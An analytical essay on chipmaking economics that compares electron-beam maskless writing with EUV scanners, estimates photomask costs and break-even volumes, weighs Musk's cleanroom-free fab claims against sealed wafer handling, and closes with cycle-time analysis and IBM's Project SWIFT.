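Wenxuecity puts the price of a Mapper machine at about $10 million. At that price, the planned machine would have roughly broken even, while the FLX-1200 was about nine times too expensive. Even this comparison is too favorable to the FLX-1200, because it wrote features that an older type of scanner can print in one exposure. *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* gives a price of $50 million for a scanner in 2015 and about 15 seconds per wafer. Compared with that scanner, the break-even price for the FLX-1200 falls to about $210,000.

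LaPedus gives a lower price for an EUV scanner, $180 million, which would reduce the figure for a one-microampere column to about $280,000. These comparisons also leave out running costs and floor space. But a fab that uses electron-beam writers saves the price of photomasks, a saving that matters more when it makes fewer wafers of each design.

A small fab has to buy a whole scanner even if it needs only a fraction of one. The scanner in the earlier example makes 75,000 wafer exposures a month, and each wafer needs 25, so a fab that started 200 wafers a month would use only 7% of the scanner's capacity. About 43 one-microampere writers could do the same work, and the fab could pay up to $5.4 million for each before a scanner became cheaper. This is the strongest economic reason for a company such as Fab2 to choose electron beams. But the break-even price is that high only because the small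 fab would leave most of the scanner's capacity unused. Spread over five years, the scanner would add almost $20,000 to the cost of each wafer there, compared with $1,300 in a fab that kept it busy. To compete with a large fab, the writers would still have to cost no more than about $360,000 each.

A fab could also use a scanner to print long parallel lines and an electron beam to cut them where the circuit needs gaps. If the cuts cover 5% of the wafer, a writer with one microampere of beam current makes them in about 18 minutes, so 65 writers can keep up with a scanner. This could replace some of the extra exposures in multi-patterning, but the fab would still need scanners.

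### What automation could change

Automation can't reduce the number of electrons a small feature needs or stop electrons from repelling each other. These limits roughly determine how many columns a fab needs for a given output. Better lenses might allow more current in each column, and better resists might make more use of each electron, but shot noise would still set a minimum dose.

The price of a column is much easier to change. Columns are small and identical, and a fab would need thousands of them, so they suit mass production better than scanners do. Matching the 48 EUV scanners that ASML shipped in 2025 would take about 31,000 one-microampere writers.

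Suppose the first writer cost $10 million and the price fell by 20% with each doubling of the number built, as it did for solar panels. The price would reach $360,000 after about 30,000 writers, which is almost exactly the number needed to match the 48 scanners. Those writers would cost about $16 billion in total, compared with $11 billion for the scanners, and later writers would be cheaper than scanners for the same output. If the price fell by only 10% with each doubling, it wouldn't reach $360,000 until the industry had built about 3 billion writers.

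So a highly automated industry might be able to replace EUV scanners with electron beams, and expand lithography without waiting for ASML, if its learning rate were close to that of solar panels. It would first have to show that a writer can print leading-edge layers with few enough defects and align them as well as a scanner does. Lin expected alignment to be an advantage, because a beam can correct for a distorted wafer as it writes and there is no mask to add errors. Mapper and KLA-Tencor both stopped before they could test that in volume production.

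## Photomask cost and delay

A fab that patterns wafers with electron beams avoids the cost of photomasks and the wait for them, both of which are greatest for the most advanced chips.

### Making a mask

More advanced chips have more layers and so need more masks. Semiconductor Engineering gives about 25 masks for a 180-nanometre process, 50 for 32 nanometres and 75 for 16. Its *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* reports that some chips needed more than 100 just before EUV arrived, because their finest layers needed multi-patterning.

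Mask makers first prepare the data with software that distorts the design's shapes to compensate for blurring by the scanner. This preparation took an average of more than 21 hours per mask for 7- to 10-nanometre processes, according to Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends* (2017).

An ordinary mask starts as a glass plate with a thin film of chrome or molybdenum silicide, which blocks light. The mask maker coats the plate with resist and puts it in a mask writer. The newest type, the multi-beam mask writer, splits electrons from one source into hundreds of thousands of beams and switches each one on or off as the plate moves. Mask makers reported an average writing time of 12.14 hours per mask on these machines (TMCnet, 2020). An EUV scanner can expose more than 2,600 wafers in that time, but the writer draws each mask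 only once.

Developing and etching then follow much as they do on a wafer. One machine inspects the pattern for defects, and another adds missing material or removes excess. Finally, the mask maker cleans the mask and usually stretches a thin transparent film called a pellicle over it. Dust that lands on the pellicle is out of focus, so it doesn't print.

EUV masks are harder to make. Each is a mirror of many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, with a light-absorbing pattern on top. A flaw buried in the mirror can spoil the pattern, and the surest way to find it is to inspect the mask with EUV light. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics says the machines that do this are very expensive and their cost is spread over few masks.

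EUV light passes through the pellicle on its way to the mask and again on its way back, so a pellicle that transmits 90% of the light wastes almost a fifth of it. Some pellicles need replacing every week, and a newer type made of carbon nanotubes lasts for fewer than 10,000 wafers. The memory maker Micron does without pellicles, so it must clean its masks more often and keep duplicates. Going without is riskier for a large AI processor because each die fills the scanner's whole field, so one serious defect on the mask would ruin every die on every wafer.

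### Mask prices and delivery times

Published prices for mask sets are estimates. Chipmakers make most EUV masks in their own mask shops, which don't set prices the way independent suppliers do. Chan-Uk Jeon, who used to run mask development at Samsung, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025) that "nobody knows" the price of masks for the most advanced products.

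| Process | Estimated price of a mask set | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | More than $1 million when new, far less now | Recent |
| 28 nm | $2 million | 2016 |
| 28 nm | $2 million to $3 million | 2025 |
| 14/16 nm | $4 million | 2016 |
| 7 nm | $8 million to $10 million | 2016 |
| 5 nm | About $30 million | 2025 |
| Leading edge | $10 million to $20 million | Recent |

The 2016 figures come from AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, whom Baas quotes in course notes at the University of California, Davis. Two papers proposing new AI chips supply the 2025 figures: *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) for 28 nanometres, and *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) for 5 nanometres, with 70 masks. The other two come from specialists interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*

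The estimates for the newest processes differ by up to a factor of three. A presentation published by EUV Litho in about 2017 assumed that one EUV mask cost $500,000, and lithography consultant Harry Levinson said in 2025 that an EUV mask cost about six times as much as an optical one. At those prices, 25 EUV masks and 45 optical ones would cost about $16 million, so $20 million seems a reasonable working figure.

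Specialists also disagree about how much of a new chip's total cost comes from masks. Jim Wiley, another consultant on the 2025 panel, called them "a dominant fraction" of one-off costs at the leading edge. Levinson cites design costs of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would make the masks a small part. Start-ups that SemiAnalysis worked with developed 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software and design. At Papermaster's price, masks would make up 11 to 20% of that cost.

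Public figures for delivery times are older. Semiconductor Engineering reported that in 2019 the eBeam Initiative, an industry forum, found that masks for processes from 7 to just under 11 nanometres took an average of 11 days. EUV masks probably take longer. According to TechInsights' *eBeam Initiative Survey Reports EUV Fueling Photomask Industry Growth* (2022), 70% of specialists surveyed in 2022 expected that they would still take longer than the best optical masks in 2024.

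Failed masks add to the delay. EUV masks had a 91% yield in the 2020 survey. If each mask fails independently, a set of 25 has only a 9% chance of being made without failures, so the chipmaker will usually have to wait for at least one replacement. Two weeks seems a reasonable estimate for a set made without failures, and four weeks for a set that needs replacements.

Mask shops may get faster, since 88% of respondents to an eBeam Initiative (2025) survey expected purchases of multi-beam writers to increase over the next three years. But some of that investment may go into the larger EUV masks that ASML and TSMC (2026) began promoting in September 2026.

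### When masks pay for themselves

*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips, notes that one-off costs dominate when a company makes few chips and become negligible when it makes enough of them. Masks become cheaper than maskless writing once

mask-set price ÷ number of wafers < extra cost per wafer of maskless writing

The break-even volume is therefore the mask-set price divided by that extra cost. The estimates below use these inputs:

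- An electron-beam writer costs $10 million, about the reported price of a Mapper machine. By Levinson's estimate, a $20 million machine paid off over five years costs $500 an hour, so the writer costs $250 an hour.
- A leading-edge chip has 70 layers, 25 of them EUV. At 2.9 hours per layer, the speed of a one-microampere beam, writing them all costs about $50,800 per wafer.
- Scanners running at full speed cost about $27 per EUV exposure and $5 per exposure on older machines, or $900 per wafer. The extra cost of maskless writing is then about $50,000.
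- A 28-nanometre chip has 50 layers, and the writer takes an hour for each, the speed Mapper designed for. The extra cost is about $12,250 per wafer.

| | Prototype | Speciality chip | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 25 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Process | Leading edge | 28 nm | Leading edge |
| Mask set | $20 million | $2.5 million | $20 million |
| Mask cost per wafer | $800,000 | $2,500 | $200 |
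| Extra cost per wafer without masks | $50,000 | $12,250 | $50,000 |
| Break-even volume | 400 wafers | About 200 wafers | 400 wafers |
| Cheaper method | Maskless, by about $19 million | Masks, by about $10 million | Masks, by about $5 billion |

These figures leave out staff and floor space and assume that the beam can print every layer well enough, which nobody has shown at the leading edge. But the first and last results are so lopsided that even large errors would not change the conclusions. With a $30 million mask set, for example, the leading-edge break-even would rise only to 600 wafers.

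The cost and delay of masks are a strong reason to write prototypes without them. For small designs, the main alternative is a shared mask set, on which several customers each buy a little space. *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) puts the price of a 2 by 2 millimetre slot at close to $100,000 on processes at about 16 nanometres and below. That is far less than the cost of a full set, but at the same price per unit of area, a slot for a die near the scanner's size limit would cost about $21 million. Start-ups can also avoid the expense by first testing their design on an older process. Aki Fujimura, chief executive of the mask software company D2S, says a new AI chip company would normally do this.

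The speciality chip is closer to the point where masks and maskless writing cost the same. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* describes a 28-nanometre chip that costs $64 to make, with 86 good dies per wafer. In a run of 1,000 wafers, masks would add $29 to each chip and maskless writing would add $142. The two methods would break even if the maskless writer cost $2.2 million instead of $10 million. For much smaller runs, maskless writing is cheaper even at today's prices. Levinson gives the example of the American B-2 bomber, which has only 19 aircraft in service, so an upgrade needs 19 chips and some spares.

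Mask cost is a weak argument for using maskless writing to make AI accelerators. At $200 per wafer, masks account for less than 1% of the price of a $30,000 wafer. EUV masks wear out, so the fab would need more than one set, but even ten sets would cost only $2,000 per wafer. An electron-beam writer would have to cost less than about $570,000 to compete with that.

### Faster revisions and Terafab's mask shop

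A company might accept a higher cost per wafer if going without masks let it improve its designs faster. Musk also wants faster design improvement, which is why he plans to put Terafab's mask shop in the same building as its production line and test equipment, creating what he calls "an incredibly fast recursive loop". *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* (Rumage, 2026) reports that this loop belongs to the research fab in Austin. According to EVwire, Musk also wants each production fab to make a single chip design, which would spread the cost of masks over an enormous number of wafers, so speed is a better reason than cost for making the masks on site.

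But masks account for little of the time a new chip takes. OpenAI and Broadcom needed nine months to get from initial design to the start of manufacturing for their Jalapeño chip, which OpenAI believes is a record for a high-performance chip, according to Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Manufacturing an AI processor such as Nvidia's Blackwell takes about six months, Cherney reports. If those six months include the masks, a new design takes about 65 weeks in total:

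| | Total time | Share taken by masks (2 weeks) | Share taken by masks (4 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design | 65 weeks | 3% | 6% |
| Revision, with 4 weeks to find and fix a fault | 30 weeks | 7% | 13% |

An on-site mask shop would save only part of this time. It would avoid shipping and could put Terafab's masks first in the queue, but it would still have to write, inspect and repair each mask. TSMC's largest competitors also run their own mask shops, so Terafab's advantage over them would be smaller than Musk implies.

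Eliminating masks might speed up the first wafer by only a few days, rather than two weeks. A fab that uses masks can start a wafer with the first few and receive the others while the wafer is in process. Writing the 70 layers with a one-microampere beam instead would also add about eight and a half days. The fab would need several beams writing each wafer at once to save more time.

An earlier launch still has some value. Suppose a new design provides 30% more computing per wafer, and the fab makes 1,000 wafers a week. Launching two weeks earlier adds as much computing as 600 wafers of the old design, worth $18 million at $30,000 each. That could justify paying to get masks sooner, but it is far less than the $5 billion it would cost to write 100,000 wafers without masks.

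The wait for masks would matter more if the other steps became much faster. If AI systems reduced design time to a few days and a fast production line finished test wafers in six weeks, a two-week wait for masks would be about a quarter of the total. Going without masks would then help a company test more designs each year. It could still use masks for volume production and order them while it tested the prototypes, but it would first have to check that circuits written by a beam behave like those printed by a scanner.

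### Writing only some layers without masks

A fab doesn't have to choose one method for the whole chip. The break-even formula also works for a single layer, with the price of one mask and the extra cost of writing that layer. With $500,000 for an EUV mask, a sixth of that for an optical one, and the same $10 million writer, the results are:

| Layer | Extra cost per wafer without a mask | Break-even volume |
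|---|---|---|
| Optical, half the area exposed | $720 | About 115 wafers |
| EUV, half the area exposed | $698 | About 700 wafers |
| EUV, small cuts covering 5% of the area | $48 | About 10,000 wafers |

The best candidates are layers with expensive masks and very little area to write, such as the cuts that divide long parallel lines. If the writer cost less than about $3.6 million, it would beat the scanner on these layers at any volume. But shot noise matters for such small cuts, and the writer has to align its cuts with lines that a different machine printed.

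Another approach is to customise only a few layers of each chip. The hardwired-neurons paper proposes a system of 16 chips whose wiring stores an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. All 16 chips would share 60 of their 70 masks, including every EUV mask, which would reduce the cost of masks from $480 million to $65 million. These figures imply that each chip's ten custom masks would cost only about $2.3 million in total. They are inexpensive because they are for coarse upper wiring.

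Taalas, a start-up that AMD agreed to buy in August 2026, has built a chip on a similar principle. It changes two of roughly 100 layers for each AI model and says TSMC can finish a customised chip in about two months, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026). That is about a third of the time a Blackwell takes, mostly because the fab has already completed the other layers. Taalas still uses masks for the two custom layers.

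An electron beam could write such layers instead. If their features are coarse enough for a resist that needs a tenth of the usual dose, the break-even volume rises from about 115 wafers to about 1,200. A company could then sell chips for many different AI models in runs of a few hundred wafers each. However, SiliconANGLE points out that a finished chip runs only the model it was built for. The fab would still need scanners for all the other layers, so the beam would shorten the wait for a new design without increasing the fab's wafer output.

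## Sealed wafer handling instead of a cleanroom

Minimal Fab uses neither photomasks nor a cleanroom, and Musk has claimed that a 2-nanometre fab could also operate without a cleanroom. Sealing the wafers off from the surrounding hall would allow the hall to be dirtier and cheaper. Large fabs already seal their wafers for most of the process, so the disagreement is about how clean the hall still has to be, especially when technicians open a machine to repair it.

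### Where contamination comes from

People shed skin, hair and fibres. Although fabs have automated much of their work, workers are still the main source of particles in their cleanrooms, according to *Study on Human Particle Generation and Motion Analysis during Operation* (Endo, Sasaki and Fukumori, 2024). Machines add particles from moving parts and from films that flake off chamber walls. The contamination sources listed in IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) also include impurities in the chemicals, the pipes that deliver them, and reactions that leave residues on wafers and their containers.

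The roadmap classes a particle as a "killer" if it is at least half as wide as the chip's smallest critical feature. The threshold for 12-nanometre lines is therefore 6 nanometres. Instruments can't detect particles this small in the ultrapure water that rinses the wafers, and the finest water filters have pores too large to catch them. A cleaner hall or a better seal would not keep these particles off the wafer, because they arrive in the water.

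Vapours are harder to stop than dust because they pass through particle filters. Acids, ammonia and organic compounds can stick to a wafer or react with it. *Clean Room Technologies for Mini-environment Age* (Kure, Sugiura and colleagues, 2007) quotes industry limits for 2010 of 500 parts per trillion for acids and 2,500 for ammonia. Fabs need separate chemical filters to meet these limits.

### How a cleanroom works and what it costs

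In a classic cleanroom, fans push air through fine filters in the ceiling. The air flows straight down, carries particles out through a perforated floor and returns to the ceiling. Higher pressure inside the room makes air leak out instead of in. People and materials bring in particles, so fabs also have strict rules on clothing and on cleaning whatever enters, as *Strategic Deployment of Effective and Efficient Methodological Controls of Foreign Material Interference* (2025) describes.

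The international standard ISO 14644-1 classifies air by particle count, with class N allowing at most 10^N particles of 0.1 micrometres or larger per cubic metre. ASML gives the limit for chipmakers as class 1, or 10 such particles per cubic metre.

The cleanroom is a modest part of a fab's cost. *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*, a guide by the software vendor iFactory, describes an advanced fab with 40,000 square metres of cleanroom that costs $15 billion to $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the facility. At $3,500 per square foot, Ellis's price for cleanroom space in fabs with sealed pods, the cleanroom would cost about $1.5 billion, or 8 to 10% of the total. That price is more than a decade old, so the true share may be higher. A fab without a cleanroom would save only part of this money, because it would still need a building, cooling and exhaust systems.

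The same is true of energy. *Clean Wet Station Having Air-Curtain System for Chemical Baths* (1988) found that much of a cleanroom's running cost came from heating, cooling and drying outside air, most of which replaced air drawn out through the chemical benches. A cleanroom-free fab also has to remove toxic fumes. A curtain of moving air over the chemical baths reduced the wasted energy, and the paper estimates that it would save about ¥1.4 million a year on one automatic cleaning machine.

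Minimal Fab's industry association claims a much larger energy saving, 96%, in a METI subsidy listing. The figure is the association's own estimate, and it compares a system for making chips in small numbers with a mass-production factory, so the saving per processor in a large cleanroom-free fab could be very different.

Getting rid of the cleanroom would also leave much of the construction work to do. In *Terafab is bullshit*, damnang2, a pseudonymous chip engineer who has worked for Samsung's foundry, cites figures from the fab builder Exyte. A large fab has about 2,000 machines, and each needs an average of 50 connections to power, gas, water and other services. Builders would still have to make these roughly 100,000 connections even if the air in the hall could be dirtier.

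### From clean halls to sealed pods

Fabs spent the 1980s making their halls cleaner. By 1986, better filters and straight downward airflow had brought the best ones to between Class 1 and Class 10 on the American scale then in use, according to *Super Clean Room* (1986). That is roughly ISO class 3 to 4. 井上, 土肥 and colleagues (1989) argued in *Super Clean Room and Contamination Control Technology* that clean air was no longer enough and that fabs also had to control the machines, materials, workers and working methods.

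Other engineers were already trying to keep a smaller space clean. *Recent Technology for Dust-free and Aseptic Environment* (1982) describes clean tunnels, which were factory-built modules that enclosed part of a production line and cost less to equip and maintain than a clean hall. Also in the 1980s, Hewlett-Packard developed sealed pods that carried wafers between machines.

Fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers took this further. A wafer travels in a front-opening unified pod (FOUP), a sealed box with a door on one side. The pod docks with a mini-environment, a small enclosure with its own fan and filters on the front of a machine. The doors open, and a robot moves the wafer through the filtered air into the machine. Kure and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the wafer is never exposed to the air of the hall. They wanted fabs to focus on cleaning the mini-environments and keep the hall only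 as clean as maintenance required.

The industry's 2005 roadmap had the same goal. It called for mini-environments to improve from ISO class 2 to class 1 by 2010, but allowed the hall to get dirtier, from class 6 to class 7 after 2012 and class 8 after 2019. Kure and colleagues considered class 8 close to an ordinary room.

Sealing a wafer in a pod can also trap contamination with it. A freshly etched wafer gives off gases that can damage other wafers in the pod, and humidity can cause an unwanted oxide film to grow on them. Digital Today reports that the risk increases the longer wafers stay inside. *Defectivity and Yield Impact From the AMC Inside the FOUP* (2017) links such gases and particles to failed devices. Removing people from the line doesn't solve the problem, which Zängle, Pfeffer and colleagues studied in fully automated power-chip fabs in *Experimental Wafer Carrier Contamination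 Analysis and Monitoring*.

Fabs can flush pods with nitrogen to keep out moisture and oxygen. IEEE expects fabs to use inert gas more widely, but warns that very dry gas makes static electricity more likely and that technicians need protection when servicing machines filled with inert gas.

### Minimal Fab's seal

Minimal Fab relies on the seal alone. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) lists this as one of the system's three main features, along with its tiny wafers and narrow tools. SemiMedia reports that electromagnets open and close the shuttle that carries the wafer. When the shuttle docks with a tool, a rubber ring seals the joint. The tool flushes the small gap between them with gas or evacuates it, and the wafer then passes through a second chamber before reaching the process chamber.

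The main evidence that sealed wafer handling can replace a cleanroom comes from two papers. *A MOSFET Fabrication Using a Maskless Lithography System in Clean-Localized Environment* (Khumpuang and Hara, 2015) checked the shipping case, the wafer carrier and the docking system separately. *Analyses on Cleanroom-Free Performance and Transistor Manufacturing Cycle Time of Minimal Fab* (Khumpuang, Imura and Hara, 2015) measured class 4 air in the process chamber and the transfer system while the surrounding room was at class 9.

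| ISO class | Maximum particles of 0.1 micrometres or more per cubic metre | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Roadmap target for mini-environments from 2010 |
| 4 | 10,000 | Inside Minimal Fab in 2015 |
| 6 | 1 million | Roadmap level for the whole cleanroom in 2007 |
| 8 | 100 million | Roadmap target for the whole cleanroom after 2019 |
| 9 | 1 billion | The room around Minimal Fab in 2015 |

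By these classes, the air inside was about 100,000 times as clean as the air outside, but still a thousand times dirtier than the target for a large fab's mini-environments. Khumpuang and colleagues also made a transistor entirely on Minimal Fab tools. It leaked only 4 picoamperes and had few electrical defects where the silicon met the insulator. The researchers concluded that contamination was low enough, which is reasonable for a simple transistor. But a particle that would destroy an AI processor might not affect Minimal Fab's much larger transistors.

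Their study also examined the time wafers spend moving and waiting, which took up about 40% of the cycle time at the 2013 trade show. Later work has made loading fast. The gap at the docking port holds only a few cubic centimetres, so a pump can empty it in seconds. Hara, Noda and Maekawa report in *Wafer loading and wafer transfer system under vacuum in Minimal Fab* (2024) that a wafer reaches the vacuum chamber of a film-depositing tool in 15 to 30 seconds. At 30 seconds a step, loading would add only about eight hours to a 1,000-step process. They were also developing a way to keep the wafer in a vacuum between tools.

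Moving parts change the volume of the chamber behind the docking port, and the resulting pressure changes could draw in dirty air. The developers had designed a system that prevented this by adjusting the flow of clean air. Yajima, Yasui and colleagues (2017), in *Cleanroom-Free Environment Control System for Minimal PLAD(Ⅱ)*, examined whether this system was necessary or a passive method would be enough. A follow-up, *Cleanroom Free Environment Control System for Minimal PLAD (3)* (2017), tested the active system on a real tool and assessed how clean the wafers stayed.

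In a 2024 experiment presented by Hiroyoshi Hongoh, Hara and colleagues looked for effects of leaving wafers waiting between steps. They made five wafers one after another, which took 202 hours. They made another five together, completing each step on all of them before starting the next, which took 285 hours. Within each wafer, the transistors' current varied by an average of 3.35% in the first group and 3.48% in the second. The team suggested that wafers in the first group picked up less contamination because they waited less. This is weak evidence, because the difference is tiny and the team didn't measure contamination. The wafers made together were also more alike.

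A seal can't remove particles already on the wafer when it arrives. In 2024, Yajima, Fujita and colleagues were still working on how to dry blank half-inch wafers without leaving particles behind (*Drying tool of wafer cleaning process in wafer manufacturing for Minimal Fab*).

### What a large die demands

The simplest formula for yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a die:

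yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

Defect density here means the number of killer defects per square centimetre that the whole process leaves. An AI die near the maximum size covers more than 8 square centimetres, while many simpler chips cover half a square centimetre or less.

| Killer defects per square centimetre | Yield of an 8 cm² die | Yield of a 0.5 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 98% |
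| 0.1 | 45% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 78% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 61% |

Real yields are somewhat better than this because processors have spare cores and memory, which let a fab sell some dies that have defects. Large dies still yield far less than small ones. A line with one killer defect per square centimetre could be profitable making small sensors, but it would produce almost no usable large AI dies.

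This is also why results from small devices are such weak evidence about AI chips. Minimal Fab's standard test wafer has 99 cells, each about 0.76 square millimetres. At one killer defect per square centimetre, more than 99% of the cells would still have none.

If 1,000 steps equally share a limit of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, each may add 0.0001 defects per square centimetre. That is one killer defect per step for every 14 wafers of 300 millimetres, or for every 8,100 half-inch wafers. At ISO class 4, a docking gap of 5 cubic centimetres contains an average of 0.05 particles. To stay within the limit, no more than about one in 400 of these particles could land on the half-inch wafer and ruin a circuit, even if loading were the only source of defects. Minimal Fab might meet that limit, since its tools flush or empty the gap before the wafer passes through. But the ISO classes used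 here cover only particles of 0.1 micrometres or more, and much smaller ones can also ruin a leading-edge chip.

The formula also shows how many extra defects a fab could accept in exchange for getting rid of its cleanroom. If doing so cuts the cost of a wafer by a share s, each good die becomes cheaper only if

extra defect density < −ln(1 − s) ÷ die area

Assuming a generous saving of 10%, the limit for an 8-square-centimetre die is 0.013 extra killer defects per square centimetre, or about nine on a 300-millimetre wafer. For a half-square-centimetre die, the limit is 0.21 per square centimetre, or about 150 per wafer. An owner who badly wanted chips might accept more defects if the fab opened months earlier.

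Splitting a processor into smaller dies would make a cleanroom-free line more practical. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the fab would have to discard 98% of its large dies but only 22% of the small ones. But it would also have to test each small die before packaging, and the package would need many more connections.

### Musk's claim and the replies

In January 2026 Musk told the Moonshots podcast that modern fabs were "getting clean rooms wrong". He bet that Tesla would have a 2-nanometre fab where "I can eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar", as quoted in HotHardware's *Musk Says Tesla Will Build A 2nm Dirty Fab*. Asked how he would protect the wafers, he said the fab would "maintain wafer isolation the entire time", according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk wants to build a dirty fab*.

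Electrek saw the remark as a sign that he might not appreciate how complex chipmaking is. But in the same interview he called building a fab "a hard thing to solve", according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

The most detailed reply is from damnang2, who points out that sealed pods are already standard. He writes that wafers have to leave the pods to enter each machine, and that their exposure to the surroundings at those moments determines the yield. He adds that a cigar releases billions of particles, along with organic vapours that damage the mirrors in EUV scanners.

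This reply leaves out the mini-environments. When a wafer leaves its pod, it passes through filtered air in an enclosure, not through the air of the hall. Filtering dirty air isn't especially difficult either. The filters described in 1982 stopped at least 99.99% of particles of 0.1 micrometres, and two in series would in principle turn class 9 air into class 1 air.

Leaks would be harder to deal with. If air from a class 9 room made up one part in 100 million of the air in a mini-environment, it would bring in as many particles as class 1 allows. A leak from a class 6 hall could be a thousand times larger before reaching that limit. Smoke would also put a heavy load on the chemical filters. Hitachi's engineers cut organic vapours in a mini-environment to a tenth or less by recirculating 80% of its air, so fabs could limit this problem. However, they would have little reason to allow smoking.

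Maintenance is the strongest argument for keeping the hall clean. When technicians open a machine, air from the hall reaches surfaces that the seal normally protects. Particles can settle there and fall onto wafers days later. An EUV scanner works in a vacuum, so vapours from the hall are most likely to reach its mirrors during a repair. A fab with a dirty hall would need to put a temporary clean enclosure around every open machine, or remove the part and repair it somewhere clean. Removing a whole tool might be practical for Minimal Fab, but not for a scanner.

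It isn't clear how far large fabs have relaxed the cleanliness standards of their halls. The 2005 roadmap projected that they would be at class 8 by now, but damnang2 says advanced fabs run at class 1 to 2. He may be describing the air around the wafers. If he means the whole hall, chipmakers have kept paying for cleaner air than the roadmap projected they would need, which suggests they still find it useful.

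Hornbeck (2026), writing in the cleanroom trade press, takes a position between the two. In *Why does Elon Musk think he can eat cheeseburgers*, she expects better seals to reduce the need for huge cleanrooms but not eliminate it. She notes that fabs must also keep temperature and humidity steady. Local control can help with this too. Hitachi built a test chamber that kept its air within 0.001°C for ten minutes. Hornbeck also cites an estimate that each square foot of cleanroom needs 50 square feet of supporting infrastructure. For a 40,000-square-metre cleanroom, that would be 2 square kilometres, so the estimate must cover much more than the building.

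Automation would help both kinds of fab. If robots ran and repaired the machines, they would replace people, the main source of particles, and a fab could filter the hall's air less often. Robots could also work inside a sealed enclosure without protective clothing. However, their joints and cables shed particles too, and many current machines would need to be redesigned before robots could repair them. Having fewer people would also make a conventional cleanroom cheaper to run, which would reduce the advantage of eliminating it.

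### An experiment that would settle it

A chipmaker could settle the question with a process that already has a steady yield. It would divide part of a fab into two areas with separate air supplies and identical machines. One area would stay at the fab's normal class, while the other would run at class 8 and then class 9. Half of each batch of wafers would go through each area, with the same pods, chemicals and waiting times.

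The main result would be the number of killer defects per square centimetre. Suppose the normal area has 0.1 and the chipmaker wants to detect an increase of 0.013, the break-even figure above. That increase would reduce the yield of an 8-square-centimetre die from 45% to 40%. Telling that difference from chance would take about 1,900 dies, or around 30 wafers, from each area.

The experiment would have to run for months to account for maintenance, because a dirty hall might produce good wafers for weeks and then lose its advantage if each repair kept a machine out of use for an extra day. Technicians would have to open every type of machine many times in both areas, and engineers would have to record how long each one took to return to normal. The experiment would also have to track vapours, which can slowly damage the scanner's optics.

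Musk's companies could run this test in their research fab in Austin, which he says will have the equipment to make and test any kind of chip (Fortune, 2026). They would first need a stable process to compare against. TSMC, Samsung or Intel could start sooner, since each already knows its normal defect density, but the test would tie up scarce machines and put valuable wafers at risk.

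## Single-wafer lines, mini-fabs and cycle time

Minimal Fab processes one wafer at a time and can finish a simple wafer in about ten hours. Engineers have tried the same approach on larger production lines since 1970, and some were very fast. But finishing each wafer sooner doesn't necessarily increase a fab's output.

### Why wafers wait

Fabs move wafers in groups called lots, usually of 25. A single-wafer machine processes the wafers in a lot one at a time. If it takes two minutes per wafer, the lot spends 50 minutes there, and each wafer spends 48 of those minutes waiting.

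Batch machines, such as furnaces and chemical baths, treat many wafers at once. According to Yamaguchi's *Japan explores the minifab manufacturing model*, a conventional furnace processes 100 to 150 wafers in four to five hours. That is only about two to three minutes per wafer, which makes furnaces cheap to use. But wafer lots often have to wait until there are enough to fill the furnace, and afterwards they all reach the next machine together and queue again.

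In a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, a lot reaches each step about every 55 minutes, so the first of the four lots needed to fill a 100-wafer furnace waits about 2.7 hours for the last. In a 2,000-wafer fab, it waits 27 hours unless the fab runs the furnace partly empty. Small fabs therefore have the most to gain from replacing batch machines.

### Little's law

Little's law, a basic result in the theory of queues, connects the two kinds of speed:

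wafers in progress = throughput × cycle time

It holds for any line that runs at a steady rate. If a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month cuts its cycle time from three months to one and a half, its wafers in progress fall from 60,000 to 30,000 and its monthly output stays the same. The fab gains a one-time release of 30,000 wafers during the change, equal to six weeks of output.

Even this release requires spare machine capacity. The 30,000 wafers are half finished on average, so completing them takes as much work as making 15,000 from scratch. If the machines are already fully used, the fab has to start 15,000 fewer wafers during the change, and it gains only 15,000 finished wafers.

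A fab can also shorten its cycle time by leaving machines idle more often, but this reduces output. In the simple queueing model used earlier, a wafer's total time at a machine that is busy 85% of the time, including the wait, is 6.7 times its processing time. Halving that total means running the machine only 70% of the time, so the fab makes 18% fewer wafers.

Removing a cause of waiting, such as breakdowns or large batches, shortens the cycle time without reducing output. Managers could then load the machines more heavily to make more wafers, but the queues would grow again and cancel some or all of the gain in speed.

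### Project SWIFT and MMST

In 1970, IBM manager Bill Harding set out to build an automated line that could turn a blank wafer into working chips in a day. IBM's existing line in East Fishkill, New York, took many weeks to make the memory chip his team chose for the test, although machines worked on each wafer for less than 48 hours of that time. Harding wanted designers to be able to test a circuit the day after they submitted it. He planned to increase output by building copies of the line, an early version of numbering up.

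His team, Project SWIFT, first shortened the process to under 15 hours, partly by dropping cleaning steps that wafers didn't need if they went quickly to the next step. It then built five sealed enclosures, each containing all the machines for the work between one lithography step and the next. A monorail carried single wafers between the enclosures and the lithography area.

The line made five continuous runs between mid-1974 and early 1975, the longest lasting 12 days. It averaged 58 wafers a day with a cycle time of about 20 hours, and its yield eventually matched the conventional line's best. By Little's law, it had about 48 wafers in progress at any time. A line with a one-month cycle time would need about 1,700 in progress to finish wafers at the same rate.

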